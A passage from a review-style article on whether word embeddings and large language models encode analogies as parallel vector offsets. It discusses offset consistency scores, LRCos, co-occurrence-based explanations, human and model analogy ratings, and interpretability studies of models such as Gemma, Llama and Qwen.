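| Derivational | 0.679 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.559 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| Lexicographic | 0.539 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 |

The PCS of every artificial relation was within 0.001 of 0.5 on average, as it should be.

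For inflections such as follow:followed, a randomly chosen cosine between two correct offsets exceeds a randomly chosen cosine between shuffled ones 85% of the time. The shuffling is almost exactly what Schluter had imagined, swapping the vectors of words within a group. If only grouping mattered, the swap would make no difference and the figure would be 50%. The inflectional offsets in word2vec are therefore regular in the sense that the parallelogram rule requires, although the test that made them famous could not show this.

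However, the regularity is loose. An average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than those of unmatched pairs. This is compatible with the failures that Rogers and colleagues found when they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using other verbs, because offsets can agree on average even when most of them individually lead to the wrong word.

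Encyclopedic relations, such as countries and capitals, show much weaker evidence of regularity than derivational ones. Their offsets are more concentrated, with an OCS of 0.198, but the score is still 0.170 after shuffling, so most of the concentration reflects where the two classes lie. Mismatched classes scored even higher, at 0.260. Fournier and colleagues suggest that these classes may lie farther apart, which narrows the angles between the lines joining them. Even random first words paired with the second words of encyclopedic relations scored 0.204, because one tight cluster is enough to give the offsets a common component. The OCS fell to zero only when both words were random. Anyone using zero as the null baseline would therefore have counted the shuffled, mismatched and half-random relations as regularities.

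A PCS of 0.559 is only slightly above chance. Part of the reason may be that in several encyclopedic relations, such as US cities and their states, many words share the same partner, so the offsets can't all be parallel. The figure is also an average over ten relations, so a few could be regular even if most are not.

Ri and colleagues later trained new embeddings on Wikipedia and computed the PCS over BATS. Skip-gram, the word2vec design, scored 0.675 and GloVe scored 0.667. Averaging the four types in the earlier study gives about 0.66 for word2vec and 0.69 for GloVe. The overall level was similar with different training text, but the order of the two embeddings reversed, so differences of a few hundredths between models probably mean little.

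They also used another measure, the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction of all the offsets, which was 0.433 for skip-gram. It looks like stronger evidence than the OCS but contains the same information. The appendix to the paper by Fournier and colleagues proves that, for N pairs, it equals

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS).

With 50 pairs, an OCS of 0.17 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.43 between each offset and the mean offset. Even offsets with an OCS of zero would average 0.14 on this measure, because each offset is part of the mean.

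### How much the offset contributes

A pattern can be reliably above chance and still have little practical use. In *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, Montalvão (2022) treated each analogy question, "A is to B as C is to what?", as a guessing game and estimated, in bits, how much each hint narrows the search. One bit halves the number of candidates, and finding one word among the 400,000 in a GloVe vocabulary takes 18.6 bits. The estimates are based on how high the right word ranks among the neighbours of C, and then among the neighbours of B − A + C.

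For inflection questions in BATS, the hint that the answer is close to C supplied 14.9 bits, and the offset added 1.9. Across all question types in BATS and the older set by Mikolov and colleagues, the offset added about 1.6 bits on average, which cut the remaining candidates to about a third. It added 5.1 bits for superlatives but only 0.5 for plurals, consistent with Linzen's finding that plurals hardly need the offset. For lexicographic relations, using the offset lost 1.0 bits, doubling the number of remaining candidates.

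In BATS, the offset helped most on encyclopedic questions, adding 2.4 bits, although GloVe's PCS for them is only 0.623, compared with 0.860 for inflections. One likely reason is that a shift shared by the whole class helps even if it carries no information about individual pairs. Moving from the region of countries to the region of capitals rules out other countries as answers, and closeness to France can then pick out Paris. Information gain and pairing consistency are separate quantities, so one can't be used to measure the other.

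### A different measure, a different winner

The choice of measure also changed which embedding came out best. Fournier and colleagues compared six embeddings on both the standard test and the PCS:

| Embedding | Standard test, inflectional | PCS, inflectional | Standard test, encyclopedic | PCS, encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 0.851 | 19.8% | 0.559 |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 0.860 | 28.1% | 0.623 |
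| BERT | 56.8% | 0.821 | 4.1% | 0.569 |
| dict2vec | 50.3% | 0.700 | 16.2% | 0.628 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 0.924 | 5.6% | 0.674 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9% | 0.651 | 1.4% | 0.513 |

Numberbatch had the most consistent offsets, as measured by the PCS, for all four types of relation, even though it answered about half as many inflection questions correctly as word2vec. On encyclopedic relations, word2vec ranked second on the standard test but fifth on the PCS.

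Most of the reversal comes from Numberbatch. Without it, the two inflectional rankings differ only in the order of word2vec and GloVe. The standard test therefore provides some information, but it can be badly wrong about an individual model, and the score alone doesn't show when that has happened. It is unclear why the test was so wrong about Numberbatch. Perhaps an embedding that draws on a database of related words places many of them close together, so that another word related to C is often nearer to the landing point than the right answer.

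The PCS is the better measure of regularity because it has a known value when there is no regularity. It is less clear whether it also identifies better embeddings. Fournier and colleagues note that Numberbatch's high rank agrees with evaluations published by its developers, which is some support, but only from one embedding.

The two measures also rank types of relation differently. On the standard test, word2vec did better on encyclopedic questions (19.8%) than on derivational ones (15.8%), but its PCS was lower for encyclopedic relations (0.559 against 0.679). Fournier and colleagues attribute the higher encyclopedic test score to the way whole classes cluster.

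### Relations that the offset misses

*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced LRCos, the classifier method that Rogers and colleagues later used to recover relations the standard test missed. LRCos replaces the question "What is related to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" with "Which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?"

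For each BATS relation, they set aside two of the 50 pairs and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The second words of the pairs (Tokyo, Beijing) were the positive examples, and the first words (Japan, China) and some random words were the negative ones. The classifier gave every word in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to the target class. They multiplied this probability by the word's cosine similarity to the first word of a set-aside pair, and took the word with the highest product as the answer.

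They compared LRCos with the standard test and with a variant of it that adds the average offset of the training pairs instead of the offset of a single pair. The results for a skip-gram embedding were:

| Relation type | Single offset | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivational | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
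| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The vectors are the same in every column. An embedding that seemed to encode almost nothing about derivations such as bake:baker contained enough information to answer nearly half of the questions about them. The method was tested on pairs it had not trained on, so it cannot simply have memorized them. Drozd and colleagues conclude that a low score on the standard test shows only that the test's method can't detect a relation, not that the embedding fails to capture it.

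LRCos doesn't show that there were hidden parallelograms, though. Its classifier learns what the second words have in common, but is trained without the pairings between first and second words. The method uses closeness to the first word to find the match. This explains why it helps so much with derivations, where the answers form a coherent class (words ending in "-ness", for example), and so little with synonyms, where they don't.

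Offsets may also perform worse as vectors gain dimensions. Drozd and colleagues varied the size of an embedding from 100 to 1,200 dimensions. For many relations, accuracy on the standard test stayed level or fell slightly as dimensions were added, while accuracy with LRCos kept rising. They suggest that the extra dimensions carry information irrelevant to the relation, which a classifier can learn to ignore but an offset includes. A low parallelogram score might therefore mean little in a large model, whose activations have thousands of dimensions and encode much besides the relation being studied.

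The supervised method, LRCos, produces yet another ranking of embeddings. Drozd and colleagues tested several embeddings, including GloVe and a compressed table of word co-occurrence counts, on the questions of Mikolov and colleagues. Averaged over categories, the compressed table scored 49.4% and GloVe 67.8% with the standard method, but with LRCos the table scored 72.6% and GloVe 70.9%.

The same thing happens with newer models. In the comparison by Mahajan and colleagues, OpenAI's ada-002 had the highest score of thirteen models on the standard offset test, 41.2%, but came sixth with LRCos, at 37.5%. An embedding model based on Google's PaLM 2 rose from 39.8% to 53.4%, and both GloVe and word2vec overtook ada-002. LLaMA3 scored about 5% with both methods, so LRCos revealed no more regularity in its vectors than the offset method did.

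Drozd and colleagues acknowledge that LRCos might not be a fair benchmark, because its trained classifier may be too good at ignoring noise. The more LRCos relies on the classifier to find the answer, the less its success shows about how the embedding is arranged.

### Checks for any measure based on offsets

The debate suggests five checks for claims about parallel offsets, and they apply to a large model's activations as much as to word vectors.

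- Compare the score with a baseline that ignores the offset. Returning C's nearest neighbour is the simplest one. Linzen also tried a more demanding baseline that drops only A and looks for a word similar to both B and C. In the embedding trained with ten words of context on each side, it answered about 32% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the full method, so more than half of the score required no offset.
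- Shuffle the pairs within each relation. If the score hardly changes, as with the OCS of encyclopedic relations, it reflects the position of the two classes, and any claim about a relation between individual items is unsupported.
- Pair up classes that have nothing to do with each other. This gives the amount of parallelism that any two clusters would produce, which in Fournier and colleagues' experiment was often more than the real relations had.
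- Reverse the direction, as Linzen did, if the method searches for an answer. The OCS and PCS pass this check automatically, because turning every offset around leaves the angles between them unchanged.
- Report each relation separately. Linzen's embeddings with two and ten words of context had similar overall accuracy. But the smaller window was far ahead on verb forms such as decrease:decreases (70% against 44%), and the larger one was far ahead on matching US cities to states (68% against 42%). An overall average also depends on how many questions each relation happens to have. In Mikolov and colleagues' set, 4,524 of the 19,544 questions are about the full list of world capitals, and only 506 are about gender, the relation behind king and queen.

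## Why do parallelograms form at all?

Nobody designed word2vec to produce parallel offsets. Several papers trace them to the training text. On this view, a table of how often words appear together already contains the parallelograms, and an embedding has them because it is a compressed copy of that table.

### Co-occurrence and mutual information

Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so researchers compare them with the count they would expect if words were scattered at random. If P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of two words and P(i, j) is the frequency of the pair, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

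PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))].

Suppose "king" is one word in 10,000 and "crown" is one in 20,000. One pair of neighbouring words in 200 million would then be "king" and "crown" by chance. If the pair actually makes up one in 10 million, it occurs 20 times as often as chance predicts, and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they co-occur less often.

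Levy and Goldberg showed in another paper from 2014 that word2vec fits its training task best when the product of two words' vectors equals their PMI minus a constant. The product here is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. (Strictly, word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words.)

For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the PMI table has 625 million cells. The table can be broken down into patterns called eigenvectors, each of which gives every word one number. Each cell is a weighted sum, across the eigenvectors, of the product of its two words' numbers. An embedding with 300 numbers per word can't reproduce every cell, so it roughly keeps the eigenvectors with the largest weights.

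In practice the copy is far from exact. Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings chosen to bring it close to this ideal. They compared each word's vector with the one predicted by a linear compression of the PMI table, and the average correlation was 0.64.

### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of why the table contains parallelograms. In this model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural. Each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by a factor that depends only on whether each word has that attribute.

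Take two attributes, royal and female, and four words. Suppose that two words co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance if both are royal or neither is, and 0.5 times as often otherwise. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 for a match and 0.8 for a mismatch. Man and queen differ in both respects, so they co-occur at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the chance rate, and their PMI is log 0.4, or −0.92. The full PMI table is:

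| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| woman | 0.18 | 0.59 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| king | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| queen | −0.92 | −0.51 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Going from the row for man to the row for woman changes the four entries by −0.41, 0.41, −0.41 and 0.41. Going from king to queen changes them by the same amounts. This happens because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each entry is a royalty term plus a gender term. The royalty term cancels when we subtract the rows of two words that differ only in gender.

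The table compresses to two numbers per word: (−0.74, −0.45) for man, (−0.74, 0.45) for woman, (0.74, −0.45) for king and (0.74, 0.45) for queen. The dot products of these vectors, minus a constant of 0.16, reproduce every cell up to rounding. The four points form a rectangle, so king − man + woman is exactly queen.

Without the logarithm, the table contains plain ratios (1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4) and has an additional eigenvector for the combination of the two attributes. This eigenvector is positive for man and queen and negative for woman and king. An embedding that includes it has an extra coordinate, which decreases by 0.63 from man to woman and increases by 0.63 from king to queen. This lowers the cosine between the two offsets from 1 to 0.33.

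Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to account for four facts about real embeddings:

1. The strongest eigenvectors of the ratio table already contain analogies. In the model, these eigenvectors are the single attributes. Combinations have smaller weights, because the strengths of the attributes (here 0.5 and 0.2) multiply to give 0.1.
2. Analogies get better as the embedding gains dimensions, and then level off. Each new dimension can add another attribute, until they are all included.
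3. Analogies work better with PMI than with plain ratios, since taking logarithms removes the combinations. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithmic version was consistently more accurate.
4. The structure survives when the word pairs of a relation are removed from the corpus.

Fourth, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) found in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* that the co-occurrences of a relation's own pairs are not the main source of its regularity. For the gender parallelogram, these co-occurrences include sentences that mention a king and a queen together. In a similar test, Korchinski and colleagues set the Wikipedia table's entries for a relation's pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell.

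Counting the cells in the model's co-occurrence table explains this. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and 65,536 cells. Each word has just one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting those pairs changes 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. The information that "queen" is female is spread over its co-occurrences with all the other words.

Korchinski and colleagues also tried adding random noise and discarding 85% of a 4,096-word vocabulary, and the analogies still held in both cases. But random noise is a mild test, because attributes in real language presumably interact in systematic ways. For example, being female would change which words appear near "monarch" differently from which words appear near "nurse". Without noise, the model's parallelograms are perfect, while those in word2vec are only approximate. The model therefore explains why offsets tend to be parallel,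 but not how far a given relation will depart from a perfect parallelogram. It also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", as Korchinski and colleagues note.

### Circles, curves and trees

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from yes-or-no variables to continuous ones, such as dates and places, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months co-occur on Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry.

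If the symmetry is exact, each row of the twelve-month table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year. The slowest wave comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, and has the largest weight if co-occurrence falls smoothly as months get further apart. Plotting one version against the other puts the months on a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Faster waves add the ripples that other researchers noticed in language models.

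Parallelogram measures would miss this regularity. On a perfect circle of months, the offset from January to February is at right angles to the offset from April to May and opposite to the one from July to August. The offset concentration score for "next month" would be −0.09, slightly below the score for unrelated directions, even though the arrangement is very orderly.

The curve for years has small kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about those wars. The vectors evidently reflect what people write about, including the fact that they write more about some years than others.

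Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words, and a 1,000-dimensional embedding still put the months in the right order around a circle. The order can be recovered from other words because, for example, "ski" appears with December more often than with August. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover it. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost.

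The experiments on large language models used Gemma 2 2B, which has two billion parameters, and recorded its activations at the last word of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". As predicted, the activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the values along the main directions of variation changed gradually across the map, both in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns texts into vectors.

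The mathematical results and the deletion experiments, however, are for word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that their geometry has the predicted shape, with some exceptions. One of the strongest patterns for states in Gemma 2 2B reflected how many pieces the model splits a state's name into, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They also didn't train a language model on altered text to see whether the circle would disappear.

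Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same reasoning to hierarchies, which Rumelhart and Abrahamson had recognized as a problem for the parallelogram rule. Words close together in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", co-occur more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart proved that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in a regularly branching hierarchy, the strongest eigenvectors that divide its branches separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate finer categories, such as birds and fish. They found this order in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. Other researchers had explained this geometry by what it lets a model do, such as changing "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry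 need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly explains why pairwise statistics matter so much in a network with many layers. It studies the average effect of attention on representations, layer by layer, and finds that this effect correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

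Context can still shift a word's vector, which a fixed table can't do. "May" is both a month and a verb, and in Gemma 2 2B its vector lies off the circle when the word appears alone. When the prompt is about months, the vector moves closer to its place on the circle as it passes through the layers.

### Do analogies come from paraphrase?

An earlier explanation, by Allen and Hospedales in *Analogies Explained* (2019), also started from PMI and used the idea of paraphrase. They say "king" paraphrases {man, royal} if the words found around "king" have the same distribution as the words found where "man" and "royal" appear together. They proved that the PMI values for "king" are then the sum of those for "man" and "royal", plus error terms that depend on how "man" and "royal" are related.

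For an analogy, the condition is that {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}. If the paraphrase is good and the other errors are small or cancel, king − man + woman lands near queen. Allen and Hospedales presented this argument as the first rigorous proof of the pattern and objected that earlier explanations relied on assumptions that fail in practice.

Fournier and Dunbar accepted the algebra but checked whether the paraphrases exist. They used the BATS analogies and the same Wikipedia text as in their test of the PMI approximation. Only 16% of the required word pairs, such as king and woman, appeared together within a five-word window. For the rest, the paraphrase error is undefined. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, did about as well on analogies as expected.

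For the pairs that did appear together, they ranked about 100 million possible pairs by how well each paraphrased the first pair of an analogy. If good paraphrases explained the analogies, the second pair should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was in the millions for 29 of the 30 relations they report.

Allen and Hospedales anticipated the problem of missing pairs and assumed a text and window large enough to avoid it. A much larger corpus would contain more of the pairs, but this wouldn't explain how word2vec worked without them. The attribute model avoids the problem because it needs only co-occurrences between single words. "King" and "woman" never have to appear in the same sentence, as long as each appears with enough other words.

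### The argument from text statistics

If this account is right, it weakens the case for reading parallelograms as a sign of reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

1. The co-occurrence statistics of ordinary text are enough to produce the pattern.
2. A system that fits text reasonably well will pick up those statistics, whatever else it can or can't do.
3. Systems that reason poorly will therefore show the pattern about as often as systems that reason well, which makes it weak evidence of reasoning.

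The first premise is well supported for word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues computed their embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of the table, without training a network, and this procedure involves no reasoning about the calendar.

The second premise is less certain. It is plausible because Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. But a large model can also change what it has learned, and LLaMA3's single-word vectors did poorly on BATS, so the pattern doesn't always appear. The premise is safest for patterns that researchers have found in both simple embeddings and large models.

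The argument also covers only what the statistics predict, so it gives no reason to dismiss a geometric pattern that appears in a language model but not in a table of co-occurrences from the same text.

A related kind of evidence comes from linear decoders, which researchers have trained to read the location of a place, or the year a historical figure died, from a language model's activations. Some took the decoders' success as a sign that the model has an internal map or timeline. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how far simple word statistics could explain such results by running the same analysis on fixed word vectors, averaging them for names of more than one word.

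These averages accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 87% for activations from Llama-2-7B. For year of death, the averages accounted for 42% to 57%, and the activations for 78%. Much of the gap arose because the averages don't identify which place or person a name refers to. On items that had fixed vectors for their individual Wikipedia articles, those vectors accounted for 79% of the variation in coordinates and 80% in year of death, compared with about 90% and 82% for Llama-2-7B.

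The language model still located places much more precisely, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. Barenholtz also notes that the article vectors had an unfair advantage, because someone had already identified the right article. The comparison shows that successful decoding is not enough to establish that Llama-2-7B has a map, though it doesn't show that the model lacks one. It also shows that fixed word vectors are a useful baseline for such claims.

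### Structure in the world

One can reply that the text's statistics reflect facts about the world. "Ski" appears near "December" because people in much of the English-speaking world ski in winter, and places in the same country share words because they share a language and institutions. A model that fits these statistics therefore learns vectors that reflect these facts, and it may use them. Karkada and colleagues take this view, writing that the representations matter because models exploit their geometry, and they give examples from earlier work.

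A statistical origin doesn't make the geometry false or useless, and the argument from text statistics doesn't depend on its being either. Word2vec also has a circle of months, but it can't answer questions about dates. If a language model can, it must be using its vectors differently, and we can't tell how from the circle alone.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which Karkada and colleagues cite, shows how misleading the circle can be. When Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "what month is six months after August?", it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model has a circle of months, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around it.

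The evidence comes from interventions. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. When they copied in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a question about months, it tended to answer February. At the point in the prompt where the model computes the sum, they could not reliably find a circle of months until several layers after that computation.

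The model does the addition with its geometry for numbers rather than with the circle, which nobody could have told from the circle alone. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve counting forward, so other models may well use the circle.

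## Do language models that complete analogies well contain parallelograms?

Large language models complete most simple word analogies well. When they do, the four words, including the model's answer, may form a parallelogram in an outside embedding such as GloVe, in the model's own activations, or in both. Psychologists have only had the first kind of evidence about people, because nobody can read off the vectors in a person's head.

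### What people answer

Peterson and colleagues collected answers from 486 people to more than 800 problems such as wrench:toolbox::goldfish:?, with about 30 answers to each. They then ranked all the words in word2vec and GloVe by three rules, to see which rule put people's answers nearest the top:

- The parallelogram rule favours words close to B − A + C.
- Plain similarity favours words close to C and ignores A and B.
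- The nearest-neighbour rule favours words close to C if A is closer to B than to C, and words close to B otherwise.

Plain similarity predicted the full spread of answers best. When it and the parallelogram rule ranked an answer differently, plain similarity gave the better rank 53.92% of the time in word2vec and 56.76% in GloVe. The margin is small, but this is a poor result for the parallelogram rule because plain similarity ignores half of the problem. The parallelogram rule was slightly better at predicting the most frequent answer to each problem, though the difference was not statistically significant.

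People in a hurry may complete an analogy A:B::C:? by just naming something related to C, so Peterson and colleagues also had 665 people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the pairs' offsets predicted these ratings best for agents and their instruments (farmer:tractor), but did not predict them at all for synonyms and opposites.

The ratings also depended on the order of the pairs. The average rating was 4.76 when people saw angry:smile before exhausted:run, and 2.36 when they saw the pairs in the reverse order. Ratings differed significantly between the two orders in 75 of 500 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so no embedding with fixed vectors can reproduce this effect. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a word pair can have several relations, and that the pair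 people see first determines which relation they look for. They leave open whether the parallelogram rule might work on vectors that change with context, as those in language models do.

### What models answer

Liu and colleagues, in a paper earlier titled *Parallelograms Strike Back*, asked whether the rule or the people were at fault. They gave 846 of the same problems to six language models, 40 times each in four wordings. They then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies, from both people and models, on the same scale from 1 to 7. All the rated analogies came from the largest of the three problem sets, which covers 20 relations.

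Raters preferred five of the six models' answers to people's answers, by up to 0.18 points. For example, given novice:inexperience::child:?, models tended to answer "immaturity", while people tended to give looser answers such as "youth".

To find out what predicted the difference in ratings, Liu and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's answers to each problem. The more closely the models' answers fitted a parallelogram in GloVe, relative to people's, the larger the models' advantage in ratings. A relative fit one standard deviation better went with an advantage about 0.2 standard deviations larger (β = 0.205 or 0.233, depending on which other predictors they included). Rarer words also went with a larger advantage, and closeness to C with a slightly smaller one.

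The models owed their advantage to consistency. Their most frequent answer to a problem made up 85% of all their answers on average, compared with 64% for people, who also gave many weaker answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model did significantly better than people and two did worse:

| Model | Rating advantage, all answers | Rating advantage, most frequent answers |
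|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.18 | not significant |
| o4-mini | 0.17 | not significant |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.13 | not significant |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.006 (not significant) | −0.10 |

Even among the most frequent answers, a better parallelogram fit in GloVe predicted higher ratings across problems. The most frequent answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B fit parallelograms significantly better than people's did, but raters did not prefer them overall.

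Plain similarity to C still predicted the models' answers better than the parallelogram rule did, placing 89% of them in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, compared with 86%. For people's answers, the figures were 84% and 78%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people value in an analogy better than it describes how people or models come up with one. To support this further, they adjusted GloVe to make its parallelograms more exact. The adjusted vectors recovered people's and models' answers better, and also predicted the ratings better.

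The ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. For diary:person::biography:?, all the models answered "subject", while people most often answered "author", which raters preferred. Both answers are defensible because a diary is both by and about a person. Liu and colleagues think that raters favour the most obvious reading of a relation, so the ratings may undervalue some of the models' answers.

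### Parallelograms in the models' own activations

Four of the six models have public weights, so Liu and colleagues could also look inside them. They recorded activations at every fourth layer, once with each word on its own and once with the words in a complete analogy sentence. They then tested how well the cosine between the two offsets predicted the ratings:

| Source of the vectors | β for predicting ratings |
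|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

The figures for the language models are for single words, combined across layers. Words in sentences gave even weaker results.

GloVe can't answer questions, yet its geometry predicted the ratings at least twice as well as the geometry of any of the four language models. Gemma-3-27B had the highest coefficient of the four but one of the smaller rating advantages. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign among these four that models with better answers have parallelograms that track quality more closely.

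A good fit in GloVe is therefore weak evidence of how a model found its answers, because the same answers copied from an answer key would form the same parallelograms.

But the low coefficients do not show that the models lack parallelograms. If a model's activations formed equally good parallelograms for every acceptable answer, the cosine would hardly vary between those answers, so it could not predict which of them people preferred. The ratings also come from people, so finding out whether a model relies on its offsets would require testing whether the offsets predict, or better still control, the model's own choices. Even GloVe's β of 0.193 is modest, since it would account for about 4% of the variation in ratings if parallelogram fit were the only predictor.

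It is also possible that Liu and colleagues looked in the wrong layers, at the wrong words or with the wrong measure.

### Layers and words

The layer matters because a model builds its representation of a word in stages. According to earlier work summarized in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), feedforward layers first add many of a subject's attributes to its activation. The relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, where attention retrieves the matching attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tested five language models on people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. In all five, linear methods could read a subject's attributes from its activation, but much less well at the first layer than in the middle and late ones. A figure that combines all layers, like those of Liu and colleagues, could therefore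 hide a strong effect in a few layers.

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) traced how three models complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". It used only problems where the model could state both facts when asked directly ("The author of *1984* is") and could not guess the answer without the first pair, so a wrong answer was more likely to be a failure of analogy than of knowledge.

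In one experiment, researchers kept information in earlier words from reaching the last word of the prompt. Blocking the first term, *Persuasion*, had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers noticeably lowered accuracy.

They also copied activations from these positions into another prompt, designed to make the model name the relation ("author of"). This worked much less often for analogies the model had got wrong than for those it had got right, although information about the individual people and books was equally present in both. A weakness of this method is that the second prompt also contained the other member of the pair, so a model that receives the activation for *1984* next to the name George Orwell might infer "author of" from the two together.

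Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the failures by replacing the first pair in the prompt with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. This corrected 32.3% of failures in Llama-2-13B, 35.6% in Qwen2.5-14B and 38.4% in Gemma-7B. For the remaining failures, they copied the activation of the second term ("Jane Austen") into the position of the word "as", which corrected another 25.9% to 38.1%. That range is for the best combination of layers, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. They tried both repairs on only three relations.

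The second repair suggests that a model can have the relation available at one word and still fail to apply it to the next. The activations for the first pair of words might then look regular even though the answer is wrong. Similarly, in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found a small set of attention heads whose output represents a relation such as "antonym" in much the same way whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. This output could represent the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. They found no representation of "previous" or "next" that was stable across question formats.

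Lee and colleagues also studied analogies between short stories. The model had to choose between a story with the same underlying structure as the original and a distractor that shared more words with it. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, a linear classifier distinguished the two kinds of story with an average accuracy of 82.9% (chance is 50%).

To compare successes with failures, they counted mutual best matches between stories. Two words, one from each story, form such a match when their activations are more similar to each other than to those of any other word in the opposite story. "House" and "lungs" matched this way in one example. When the model chose correctly, the original story had more mutual matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers.

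This links geometry to success within a single model, which the ratings study did not do. But the count measures closeness between corresponding words and doesn't involve offsets, so it is not evidence of parallelograms. Some distractors may also resemble the original more than others do, which would give them more matches and make them more tempting, even if the model never used the matches to decide.

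In part of their study, Liu and colleagues put the words into a sentence, which creates another difficulty. These models compute each word's activation from that word and the ones before it. In "king is to queen as man is to woman", the activation for "king" therefore contains nothing about the analogy, while the activation for "woman" can reflect all of it. The offset from "king" to "queen" mixes the difference in meaning with a difference in context, which may be why words in sentences predicted the ratings less well than single words.

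### Relations that are not fixed offsets

The cosine between offsets can also miss a relation that a model represents consistently. In the circle of months, for example, the twelve offsets point in different directions, but one matrix, which rotates the circle by 30 degrees, takes every month to the next.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tested this more general idea on relations from BATS. The method multiplies a word's middle-layer activation by a matrix and compares the result with the model's final-layer activation for the related word. The match was good for many relations, including grammatical ones. The matrix comes from the model's derivatives, which describe how the final activation responds to small changes in the earlier one, so the match is less open to the objection that a flexible method can fit anything. But the matrix connects two layers,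 so its success doesn't imply any particular arrangement of words within one layer.

Some models appear to add a vector when they answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They found that when these models name a capital city, uppercase a word or form a past tense, a key step often amounts to a feedforward layer adding a vector.

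A small one-layer network in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* also learned to complete analogies by vector addition. It was trained on two sets of invented items, with the relations in one set matching those in the other. A special symbol, f, meant "give the matching item in the other set". As the network learned to supply matches it had not seen in training, the vector for f came to point in nearly the same direction as the offset from each item to its match, as the parallelogram rule requires.

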